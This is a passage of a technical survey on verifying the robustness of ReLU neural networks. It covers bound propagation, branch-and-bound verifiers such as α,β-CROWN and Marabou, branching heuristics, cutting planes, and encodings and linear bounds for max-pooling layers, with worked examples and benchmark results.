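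The result is a bound of the form w·x + d. Over the perturbation set B(c, ε), its minimum is

w·c + d − ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

since each input moves by ε in the direction that lowers the sum.

Linear bounds improve on interval arithmetic by collecting terms. For x + (−x), the coefficients cancel and the bound is exactly 0. Weighted sums preserve the dependence between values, which weakens only where a line replaces a ReLU.

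Each line depends on the range [l, u] of its neuron's input. The verifier computes this range with the same procedure, treating that input as the network's output, and works from the first layer to the last. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. Their certified radii were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using other pairs of lines.

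### Optimised slopes

With the slopes α₁ and α₂ for the first two ReLUs, back-substitution in the example gives

f(x) ≥ 0.6 + α₁x − α₂x − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.15 + (α₁ − α₂ − 0.75)x.

The minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.15 − |α₁ − α₂ − 0.75|. If the slopes are both 0 or both 1, the minimum is −0.9, no better than interval arithmetic. With α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 0, the minimum is −0.15, the same as the linear program's value.

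CROWN fixes each slope by a simple rule, but α-CROWN, which originated in *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as parameters and raises the bound by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps without losing soundness.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

In the example, no choice of slopes gives a bound higher than −0.15. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that every method that relaxes each neuron separately has such a limit. The triangle is the tightest convex region for a single ReLU, so the linear program that combines all the triangles gives the best bound any of these methods can reach. The paper proves that the same limit applies to dual methods, which attach multipliers to the network's equations and maximise the resulting lower bound.

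The team then measured how much the limit matters, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs to optimality for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The optimal relaxation certified only slightly larger radii than a fast existing method. The smallest perturbations that PGD found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. PGD may have missed smaller perturbations, which could explain part of that gap. But the relaxation also certified far fewer test images at a fixed ε than an exact MILP solver did, so better optimisation of the same triangles would not have closed the gap to the exact results.

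### The branch-and-bound algorithm

Splitting a neuron into its two phases removes its triangle, because each phase is linear. Branch and bound does this only where it has to:

1. Put the whole problem on a list of open cases.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the case is proved.
3. If not, run the real network on the input where the relaxed margin is smallest. If the real margin there is zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample.
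4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron, and add two cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
5. Repeat from step 2. When the list is empty, the network is robust.

In the example, the first lower bound on the margin is −0.15, attained at x = 0. The real margin there is 0.1, so x = 0 is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits on the sign of x + 0.5. When the third ReLU is active, its output is exactly x + 0.5, and the margin is at least 0.1 + |x| − x ≥ 0.1. When it is inactive, its output is 0 and x is at most −0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof even though the first two ReLUs still use triangle relaxations.

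Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, set out why the algorithm is sound and complete for ReLU networks. It is sound because the bound for each case is sound and the cases together cover every input. It is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs. In the worst case, the verifier splits them all, and each remaining case is a linear problem with no relaxation left, so its minimiser is a real input with exactly that margin. (Softmax and other smooth functions have no finite set of linear pieces, so this argument does not cover them.)

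A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu prototypes, which have five, but the number of resulting boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Most verifiers therefore split neurons for images.

### Split constraints as multipliers

After a split, plain bound propagation can replace the triangle relaxation with the correct line, but it cannot use the condition that defines the case. In the inactive case of the example, it gives f(x) ≥ 0.6 + (α₁ − α₂)x and then minimises this bound over all of [−1, 1], although this case requires x ≤ −0.5. Its best bound is 0.6, while the linear program gives 1.1.

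β-CROWN, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the missing condition with a multiplier. If a case requires z ≤ 0, then βz is zero or negative for every β ≥ 0, so adding it to the lower bound leaves the bound valid throughout the case. If the case requires z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz instead. It does this during back-substitution, when it reaches the layer of the split neuron, and minimises over the whole perturbation set as before. In the example, α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1 and β = 1 give

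0.6 − x + (x + 0.5) = 1.1,

which matches the linear program.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose it has made the first ReLU active and the third inactive, which requires both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.5. Adding β(x + 0.5) and subtracting βx raises the bound by 0.5β, so a large enough β makes the bound positive and closes the case. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier bound propagation missed many empty cases, which made the search incomplete unless the verifier ran computationally heavy extra checks.

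Gradient ascent tunes the slopes α and the multipliers β together. For fixed neuron ranges, the best bound it can reach equals that of a linear program with the split constraints. β-CROWN can reach a tighter bound by also optimising the slopes and multipliers used to compute the ranges of earlier layers. An ordinary linear-programming verifier computes those ranges once and keeps them fixed.

### Processing many cases at once

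The main practical advantage of back-substitution over linear programming is its speed on a GPU. All cases share the network's weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a verifier can stack these numbers for thousands of cases and apply each back-substitution step to all of them with the same matrix operations. Standard linear-programming solvers run mainly on CPUs and are hard to parallelise in this way.

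*Fast and Complete* reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best verifiers of 2020. Wang and colleagues included split constraints, and their method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. They built these methods into the verifier α,β-CROWN, which most later research uses as a baseline.

The search is useful even if it runs out of time, because the smallest bound among the open and proved cases is always a valid lower bound for the whole problem. When it was stopped early, the method verified more images than semidefinite programming, a tighter kind of relaxation, in about a thousandth of the time.

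### Choosing the next neuron

A poor split doubles the work without improving the bound. In the example, suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x instead of x + 0.5. If it keeps the old range for the third ReLU, both cases still have a bound of −0.15 at x = 0. If it recomputes the range in each case, both bounds rise to 0.1. The benefit of a split depends on how it changes the ranges of the other neurons, which takes a lot of computation to calculate for every candidate.

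BaBSR, a standard rule, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the result, then picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses these estimates only to make a shortlist, then computes the new bounds for each split on the list and picks the split with the best bounds.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extended the trial to two successive splits. Because this takes a lot of computation, they used it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects the most cases. In Marabou, they scored each split as *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of other neurons it stabilises in its two cases. This favours balanced splits, since stabilising five neurons in each case scores 2.3, whereas nine and one scores 0.8. The trials can also show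 that a neuron never needs splitting. If its input is positive in both cases of a trial split, it is positive in the original problem too.

On a benchmark about patterns of neuron activity, lookahead raised the number of problems that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. On the MNIST networks the change was small, and Marabou solved slightly fewer problems for two combinations of network and rule. The overhead is noticeable on easy problems. The solving time for one rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, where FSB already looked one split ahead, looking a second split ahead made proofs that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average, but solved only two more of the 1,072 problems.

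Another approach uses the false counterexample to choose which neuron to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons whose outputs have equal weight. The first has inputs in [−2, 18] and the second in [−4, 4]. If their inputs at the false counterexample are 8 and 0, the first neuron's upper line is 1 above its true output and the second's is 2 above. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes the larger error, whereas a rule based on interval width would split the first.

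DRG-BaB finds the input x* that minimises the linear bound w·x + d, which requires only the signs of w. It then scores each neuron by the size of its weight in the back-substituted bound, multiplied by the gap between its upper line and its true output at x*. Neurons with positive weights score zero, because their error comes from the lower line, whose slope the optimiser can still adjust. Counting those errors as well raised the average number of splits on one CIFAR-10 network from 578 to 43,855.

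The shortcut for x* fails in the one-input example. The linear program has its minimum at x = 0, where only the third ReLU has a positive score, 0.25, so the rule would choose correctly using that point. But the signs of w always give a corner of the perturbation set, here −1 or 1, where each upper line meets its ReLU and every score is zero. With many inputs, a corner rarely puts every neuron at the end of its range, so the scores remain informative.

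These are the average numbers of splits and times that Li and colleagues measured, all inside α,β-CROWN:

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

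On the wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, but a few very large searches raised its average. FSB needed the fewest splits on every network and was the fastest on three of the four. Trying the splits still seems to be worth the computing time on hard problems.

### Choosing the next case

The verifier must also decide which open case to examine next. If the network is robust, the order hardly matters, because the verifier has to prove every case. If a counterexample exists, examining its case early can avoid most of the search.

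Oliva, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, scores each open case by

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · bound/lowest bound,

where K is the number of ReLUs, the lowest bound is the most negative one so far, and λ is 0.5. A deep case has less relaxation left, so a negative bound there is more likely to be real. In practice the second term dominates: in a network with 3,172 ReLUs, thirty levels of depth add only about 0.005. One version of Oliva always follows the highest score. Another sometimes picks a lower one at random, and does so less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck in an unpromising part of the tree.

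On 690 problems for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the first version of Oliva was typically about twice as fast as the same verifier with first-come, first-served order, and up to 81 times as fast. As expected, the gains came mainly from problems with counterexamples, while proofs took about as long as before. Oliva also solved far more of the CIFAR-10 problems than α,β-CROWN. On one network, for example, it solved 154 of 173, compared with 58 for α,β-CROWN. But every tool ran on an eight-core CPU machine, and α,β-CROWN was designed to use a GPU.

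Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include some of Oliva's developers, reported more mixed results in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. They ran Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, again on eight-core CPUs. Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7, but Oliva completed only 284 proofs compared with α,β-CROWN's 364, so Oliva is better suited to finding errors than to certifying robustness.

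The verifier BMiner saves time by skipping some of the bound computations that an ordinary verifier does at every split. Along a path down the search tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. BMiner uses the bounds computed so far to estimate where this will happen, splits several neurons at once to get there, and then finds the exact point by binary search. It also adds the branches it passed to the list of cases still to check, so it leaves no inputs unchecked.

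The bounds in α,β-CROWN do not always rise after a split, because the verifier re-optimises the slopes for each case. Ren and colleagues found that the bounds rose steadily along 97% to 99% of the paths for four networks and 72% for a fifth. A wrong estimate slows verification but does not affect soundness. Compared with α,β-CROWN, BMiner cut the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, but took 17% longer in the worst case. It solved 385 problems, 14 more than α,β-CROWN.

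### Cutting planes and multi-neuron relaxations

A tighter relaxation can overcome the single-neuron limit without splitting into cases. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) observed in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that the triangle relaxation depends only on a neuron's weighted sum z, not on its individual inputs. Take a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangle's upper bound is a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At (1, −1) this allows a = 1, although the true output is 0. Because both inputs lie in [−1, 1], a also cannot exceed x₁ + 1 or x₂ + 1. The bound a ≤ x₂ + 1, together with a ≥ 0, forces a = 0 at that point.

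Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived all the inequalities of this kind, which together describe the tightest convex region for one ReLU with several inputs. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but a verifier can add them only as needed. After each solve, a linear-time procedure finds the inequality that the current solution violates most, and the verifier adds it and solves again. Such an inequality, which holds for the real network but excludes a false solution of the relaxation, is called a cutting plane. The paper's fast propagation method, which chooses its upper lines from these inequalities, verified more cases than a linear program over all the triangles could.

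This does not help with f, where each ReLU has only one input. There, the relaxation must link several neurons. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the three ReLU outputs. Moving the input of a ReLU up by 0.5 raises its output by at most 0.5, so a₃ ≤ a₁ + 0.5. The triangles alone allow a₁ = 0 and a₃ = 0.75, which this inequality excludes. Inserting it gives

0.6 + a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≥ 0.1 + a₂ ≥ 0.1,

and the proof is complete without a split. Bound propagation can include such a cutting plane in the same way as a split constraint, by adding a multiple of a₃ − a₁ − 0.5, which is never positive. Later versions of α,β-CROWN do this, and derive some of their cutting planes from cases that the search has already closed.

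Linking every possible group of neurons would take too much computation, because the number of groups is enormous. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore link only two or three neurons from one layer at a time. They choose them with a modified branching score, because the neurons most worth splitting are also those whose triangles loosen the bounds most. For each combination of signs, their method looks for the smallest constant that makes the inequality valid, by computing a constant for every combination of phases and keeping the largest. For a₃ − a₁ in the example, the three possible combinations of phases give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the constant is 0.5, as above. Two neurons require four such inequalities, and three require twenty.

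Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou as a step before the search and tested it on 344 robustness queries about small fully connected MNIST networks. Marabou solved 301 queries with the new step and 202 with DeepPoly's bounds alone. When they linked nearly all the neurons in every layer, Marabou solved only 94, because computing the inequalities used up most of the time limit of almost four hours. Most of the improvement came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On many easy queries, the extra step made Marabou slower. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen links can help Marabou solve many more queries. Shmuel and Katz did not compare their method with α,β-CROWN, so it is unclear whether the links would help as much in a verifier that already uses optimised slopes and cutting planes.

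## Exact encodings of max-pooling

A ReLU has one input and two linear cases. A max-pooling value p = max(a₁, …, aₙ) has n inputs and n linear cases, one for each input that can be the largest. The usual pool covers a 2×2 square and has four cases. Ten such pools have about a million combinations of cases, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs. (Average-pooling is a weighted sum, so it needs no special encoding.)

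Bounds also reduce fewer pools than ReLUs to a single linear case. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set, whereas a pool reduces to one case only if the same one of its n inputs stays the largest throughout. This may be uncommon, because pools compare neighbouring positions in an image, which often have similar values.

### Splitting on the largest input

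The most direct encoding splits the problem into n branches, where branch i assumes that aᵢ is the largest input and sets p = aᵢ. Ehlers built this into Planet, whose SAT solver has one Boolean variable for each input of each pool. The linear program contains p ≥ aⱼ for every input from the start, so adding p = aᵢ forces aᵢ to be the largest. If two inputs tie, either branch covers it. The SAT solver can learn conflict clauses that combine pool choices with ReLU phases.

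Marabou splits max-pooling constraints into cases, as it does with ReLUs. Wu and colleagues explain that for each input aᵢ to a pool with output p, it introduces a variable sᵢ = p − aᵢ with sᵢ ≥ 0. Choosing input i as the maximum then only requires adding the bound sᵢ ≤ 0.

This split completes the proof for the running example at ε = 0.5, where interval arithmetic gave only p ≥ 0. Both ReLUs are always active, so a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5].

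- If a₁ is the largest, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, so x₂ ≥ 0. Therefore p = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5.
- If a₂ is the largest, then x₂ ≤ 0. Therefore p = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5.

The margin, p − 0.3, is at least 0.2 in both cases, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic is precise enough within each case because the split halves the range of x₂.

A linear program can prove this without the split, as it did at ε = 0.6, because the constraints p ≥ aᵢ bound p from below by exactly the maximum. Verification is harder when the proof requires an upper bound on p, for example because p raises the logit of a rival class.

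### One binary variable per input

The MILP encoding supplies this upper limit with a binary variable δᵢ for each input:

p ≥ aᵢ and p ≤ aᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − δᵢ) for every i, with δ₁ + … + δₙ = 1.

Exactly one δᵢ is 1, and for that input the two constraints give p = aᵢ. For every other input, the constant Mᵢ must be large enough that the upper constraint always holds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) both set Mᵢ to the largest upper bound of any input minus the lower bound of aᵢ. Tjeng and colleagues leave the upper bound of aᵢ out of that maximum, since another input is the largest whenever δᵢ = 0. If a₁ lies in [0, 10] and a₂ in [0, 1], this reduces M₁ from 10 to 1.

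A 2×2 pool therefore needs four binary variables and nine constraints. When the solver branches on δᵢ, one branch fixes aᵢ as the maximum and the other only rules it out, leaving n − 1 candidates.

Large constants loosen the relaxation and can also cause numerical errors. On a vehicle-collision benchmark, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found that the solver sometimes returned invalid counterexamples when the MILP encoding required only a feasible solution, but not when the encoding minimised the network's output.

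The same encoding can combine all the rival classes into one query, because the largest rival logit is itself a maximum.

### Rewriting the pool as ReLUs

The third treatment uses the identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

A ReLU can express the maximum of two numbers exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). If a is larger, the right-hand side is b + (a − b) = a. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and the right-hand side is b. Each use of the identity removes one candidate, so a pool with n inputs needs n − 1 ReLUs. For four inputs, a verifier can take the maximum of each of two pairs and then the maximum of the two results, or it can keep a running maximum and compare it with one new input at a time. Both methods take three ReLUs.

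After this step, any verifier for ReLU networks can handle the max-pooling layer. The original Reluplex did not support max-pooling, so *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* used the pairwise version to include Reluplex in a comparison. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the running maximum but relaxes its ReLUs instead of solving them exactly.

Rewriting max-pooling with ReLUs creates unnecessary cases. Three ReLUs have eight combinations of phases, although only four inputs can be the maximum. If the larger input of the first pair exceeds both inputs in the second pair, it does not matter which of those two is larger, but the solver may still split on the ReLU that compares them. Ehlers cited the extra nodes as a reason to support max-pooling directly.

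### Dropping inputs and moving ReLUs

Before encoding a max-pool, Tjeng and colleagues remove any input aᵢ whose upper bound is no greater than the largest lower bound among the inputs, since it cannot be larger than all the others. For the ranges [0.5, 0.9], [0.2, 0.6], [0.1, 0.4] and [0, 0.3], the largest lower bound is 0.5, so the last two inputs are removed and two cases remain. Their verifier also stops refining an input's bounds once it can rule that input out.

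Comparing ranges misses some of these inputs. If a₁ = x + 0.1 and a₂ = x, with x between 0 and 1, the ranges overlap although a₁ is always larger. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) describes a more precise test for pools whose inputs are affine functions. For each input, a linear program finds the greatest amount by which it can exceed all the others at once, which is −0.1 for a₂. If this amount is zero or negative, the input is never strictly the largest, and the verifier can drop that input as long as it keeps one of any inputs that always tie.

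A second simplification applies when a ReLU layer comes directly before the pool. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so it does not change which input is the largest:

max(ReLU(z₁), …, ReLU(zₙ)) = ReLU(max(z₁, …, zₙ)).

The verifier can therefore pool first and apply a single ReLU to the result, which replaces four ReLUs with one in a 2×2 pool. This is valid as long as no other layer uses the separate ReLU outputs.

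In the running example at ε = 0.6, both ReLUs are unstable. After the exchange, one ReLU remains, with input max(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). This input is at least x₁, which is at least 0.4, so the ReLU is always active and the verifier can delete it.

VGG-16, a large network that Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 competition's benchmarks, has five max-pooling layers with 2×2 pools and 1,530,368 outputs in total. The MILP encoding needs about 6.1 million binary variables for these layers. Rewriting every pool adds about 4.6 million ReLUs to the 13.6 million already in the network. Moving the ReLUs behind the pools removes as many as the rewriting adds.

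These are upper limits, because the verifier has to encode only the pools in which a different input can become the largest. If a perturbation affects a single pixel, the two convolutional layers before the first pooling layer spread the change to a 5×5 patch in each of 64 channels. The change reaches at most 576 of the 802,816 pools in that layer, though the affected area grows in later layers.

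### How tight the relaxations are

All three treatments are exact once the solver has fixed every case, but before that they differ in how loosely they constrain the output. In the running example at ε = 0.5, each hidden value lies in [0, 2], so Tjeng and colleagues' formula gives M₁ = M₂ = 2. At the centre, (1, 0), both hidden values are 1, so the exact value of p is also 1. However, the relaxation allows p to reach 2 there if each δ can be ½.

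The constant is too large because it combines the highest value of one input with the lowest value of the other, and these two values may not occur together. Anderson and colleagues instead use the largest possible difference between the two inputs. Here a₂ − a₁ = −2x₂ is at most 1, and so is a₁ − a₂. With 1 in place of 2, the relaxation allows p to reach only 1.5 at the centre. No convex relaxation can lower this limit, because p is 1.5 at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the centre lies halfway between them.

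With two inputs, the ReLU rewriting has the same relaxation as the MILP encoding if both use the same bounds on the difference. With more inputs, they diverge. Take four inputs that vary independently between 0 and 1. When all four are 0, the true maximum is 0, but the relaxations allow larger values:

| Encoding | Largest p allowed when all inputs are 0 |
|---|---|
| ReLUs, comparing pairs | 1 |
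| ReLUs, running maximum | 0.875 |
| One binary variable per input | 0.75 |
| Anderson and colleagues' full formulation | 0 |

The rewriting is the loosest because each comparison adds its own relaxation error to that of the previous one. The full formulation is exact at this point because it adds more inequalities, which in this example amount to

p ≤ min(a₁, δ₁) + min(a₂, δ₂) + min(a₃, δ₃) + min(a₄, δ₄).

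If δₖ = 1, the right-hand side is aₖ, so the constraint is valid. If every input is 0, the constraint forces p to be 0 for any values of δ.

Anderson and colleagues call an encoding sharp if its relaxation allows only the smallest convex region that contains the function's graph. They call it ideal if, in addition, every corner of the relaxation has whole-number values for the binary variables. A solver that optimises over a single pool with an ideal encoding can therefore find a valid solution without branching. Their formulation for the maximum of several affine functions over a box is sharp and stays sharp after any of the binary variables are fixed. For two functions, it is also ideal.

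An ideal encoding for larger pools also exists, but it requires a separate copy of the pool's input variables for each case. The sharp formulation avoids these copies, but its number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Each inequality takes the coefficient of each input variable from one of the functions, so four functions of 16 variables can require up to 4¹⁶ inequalities, or about 4.3 billion. The solver can add them as cutting planes when needed, and finding the most violated one is fast because the best coefficient for each variable can be chosen independently.

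This works only if the pool's inputs are affine. In a typical convolutional network they are ReLU outputs, but swapping the ReLU and the pool, as described above, puts the pool directly after the convolution. The verifier can also treat the pool and its ReLU as one maximum, max(0, z₁, …, z₄), with five cases.

It is unclear how much time this saves on networks with max-pooling, since Anderson and colleagues tested only ReLU networks. On 100 MNIST queries with ε = 0.1, the geometric mean time was 174 seconds with the added inequalities, 1,233 seconds with the ordinary MILP encoding and 890 seconds with the encoding that copies the variables. The guarantees also apply to only one neuron or pool at a time. Combining ideal encodings does not necessarily produce an ideal encoding of the whole network, so the solver may still have to branch.

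### Which verifiers use which encoding

Planet and Marabou split into cases according to which input is largest, while Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify uses one binary variable per input. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN propagates bounds through max-pooling directly, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, and uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks. Some newer tools do not support max-pooling yet. For example, Bright, which came seventh in 2026, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

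A complete verifier can also avoid encoding most of the pools. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, a tool that disconnects a deep pooling layer from the layers before it and lets each pooled value vary freely within its computed range. The query then no longer includes the earlier layers. If the smaller network is robust, so is the original, because the smaller network allows every pooled value that the original can produce. If the solver finds a counterexample that does not hold for the original network, CNN-Abs reconnects some of the pools and runs the solver again.

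CNN-Abs solved 13% more queries than plain Marabou in a test of 900 queries about three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, for ε between 0.01 and 0.03. On the queries that both tools solved, CNN-Abs took 15.7% less time on average. Nearly all the benefit came from robust inputs, because on non-robust inputs CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before it found a real counterexample.

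## Linear bounds for max-pooling

Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with a line below it and a line above it. A pool p = max(a₁, …, aₙ) has several inputs, so its bounds are planes, or hyperplanes when n > 2, and there are many reasonable ways to choose them. As with ReLUs, the verifier uses the lower bound where p raises the margin and the upper bound where p reduces it.

### Lower bounds from weighted averages

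The maximum is at least as large as each of its inputs, so p ≥ aᵢ is valid for every i. It is also at least as large as any weighted average of them:

p ≥ w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

A verifier only needs to consider linear lower bounds that are weighted averages of the inputs. By the minimax theorem, any linear function that stays below the maximum throughout the inputs' ranges also stays below one of these averages.

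In the running example at ε = 0.5, the weights decide whether the proof succeeds. The hidden values are a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]. A single input gives p ≥ x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which is no better than interval arithmetic. In the equal average x₂ cancels, so

p ≥ (a₁ + a₂)/2 = x₁ ≥ 0.5.

The margin is then at least 0.2, which is its exact minimum, so the verifier has proved robustness without a case split. The weights need not be equal. With weight w on a₁, the bound is x₁ + (2w − 1)x₂, and its minimum exceeds 0.3 for any w between 0.3 and 0.7.

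The equal average also works when the ReLUs are unstable. If both lower lines have slope 1, then p ≥ ((x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂))/2 = x₁ ≥ 1 − ε, which proves robustness for every ε below the true radius of 0.7. Using a single input as the lower bound proves robustness only for ε below 0.35.

Several well-known methods use a single input anyway. DeepPoly takes the input with the largest lower bound. Two later methods take the input whose range has the largest midpoint. They are Ti-Lin, from *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022), and MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024). In the example the two ranges are identical, so all three methods pick an input arbitrarily and fail. CNN-Cert, an older method that does worse than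 these three in most published comparisons, computes its weights from the ranges. Its formula, which Ostrovsky and colleagues restate, gives both inputs a weight of ½ here, and the proof succeeds.

A linear program can avoid choosing weights in advance by including p ≥ aᵢ for every input, as Planet does. The solver then in effect finds the best weights for the margin in question. Ostrovsky and colleagues point out that no linear lower bound can improve on these constraints combined. A bound-propagation verifier could get the same benefit by tuning the weights with gradient ascent, as it does with ReLU slopes, because any weights are valid.

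### The upper plane

Upper bounds are harder because the maximum curves upwards, so a plane above it must leave a gap somewhere. MaxLin's plane depends only on the input with the largest upper bound. Call that input aᵢ, with range [lᵢ, uᵢ], and let uⱼ be the second-largest upper bound. No other input can exceed uⱼ, so

p ≤ max(aᵢ, uⱼ).

The right-hand side depends on one variable and has a single bend, like a ReLU. It therefore lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, which are uⱼ at aᵢ = lᵢ and uᵢ at aᵢ = uᵢ. That line is MaxLin's upper bound:

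p ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (aᵢ − lᵢ).

If lᵢ ≥ uⱼ, then aᵢ is always the largest input and the verifier uses p = aᵢ.

Suppose a₁ lies in [0, 4] and a₂ in [0, 2]. The plane 2 + a₁/2 equals the maximum at three corners of the box, (0, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 2), and exceeds it by 2 at (0, 0). Checking the corners is enough to confirm the bound, because the maximum minus a linear function is convex and so reaches its highest value at a corner.

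The same reasoning covers the other methods. Choose a threshold t that is at least as large as every input's lower bound. Then

p ≤ t + ReLU(a₁ − t) + … + ReLU(aₙ − t).

If no input exceeds t, the right-hand side is t, which is enough. If the largest input does exceed t, its own term makes up the difference. Replacing each ReLU with the upper line of its triangle gives a plane:

p ≤ t + Σᵢ max(0, uᵢ − t)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (aᵢ − lᵢ).

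The upper bounds of DeepPoly, CNN-Cert, Ti-Lin and MaxLin all have this form and differ only in t. The table compares them on four inputs with lower bounds of 0 and upper bounds of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last two columns give the plane's height at the centre of the box, where the true maximum is 2, and at its highest corner, where the true maximum is 4.

| Method | Threshold t | t here | At the centre | At the highest corner |
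|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | largest upper bound | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MaxLin | second-largest upper bound | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ti-Lin | third-largest upper bound, or the largest lower bound if higher | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| CNN-Cert | computed from all the ranges | 1 | 4 | 7 |

At t = 4 every ReLU term vanishes, so DeepPoly's bound is just the constant 4, the same as interval arithmetic.

CNN-Abs, a tool by Ostrovsky and colleagues, passes its bounds to a linear program, which can use several planes at once. CNN-Abs supplies three, with the threshold t set to the largest lower bound, the smallest upper bound that is not below that lower bound, and the second-largest upper bound. The third threshold gives the plane that MaxLin adopted two years later. CNN-Cert's threshold always lies between the first two. In that range the formula is linear in t for fixed inputs, so at every input one of the two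 end planes is at least as tight as CNN-Cert's. On a small network with two pools, the three planes lowered the upper bound on the output from 7 to 6.5, while a combination of the Planet, DeepPoly and CNN-Cert bounds left it at 7.

In the CNN-Abs experiments, the tool found 526 queries robust, and linear programs proved 147 of these before any search. The experiments did not measure how many of the 147 proofs depended on the new planes.

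3DCertify, which verifies networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, searches for planes instead of using a fixed formula. It generates candidates with the double description method, an algorithm that lists the faces of a convex region, and then chooses among them. Xiao and colleagues observe that this search makes 3DCertify slow.

### What "tightest" means

The Ti-Lin paper calls a pair of bounds neuron-wise tightest if the volume between them is as small as possible over the ranges of the pool's inputs. These ranges form a box, and the volume under a plane over the box is the size of the box times the plane's height at the box's centre. The tightest upper plane is therefore the one that is lowest at that centre.

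In the example above, no valid plane can be lower than 3.5 at the centre. The centre is halfway between the opposite corners (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 2, 1), where the plane must be at least as high as the maxima, 4 and 3. The same argument gives a limit of (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2 for any pool in which no input is always the largest. Ti-Lin and MaxLin both reach this limit. Raising the threshold t slightly raises the constant term by the same amount and lowers each active ReLU term at the centre by half that amount. When exactly two terms are active, these changes cancel, so every threshold between the second- and third-largest upper bounds gives the same volume.

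The MaxLin paper uses a different criterion, block-wise tightest, which measures the volume for an activation layer and the pool together. It argues that the earlier definition ignores how neighbouring layers interact, and it proves that MaxLin's upper plane is block-wise tightest after a ReLU layer. But MaxLin and Ti-Lin also tie under this criterion. For an input in [l, u], the upper line of a ReLU's triangle maps the middle of the input range to u/2, the middle of the output range. The height at the centre of the block therefore equals the height at the centre of the pool, and both methods again reach (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2.

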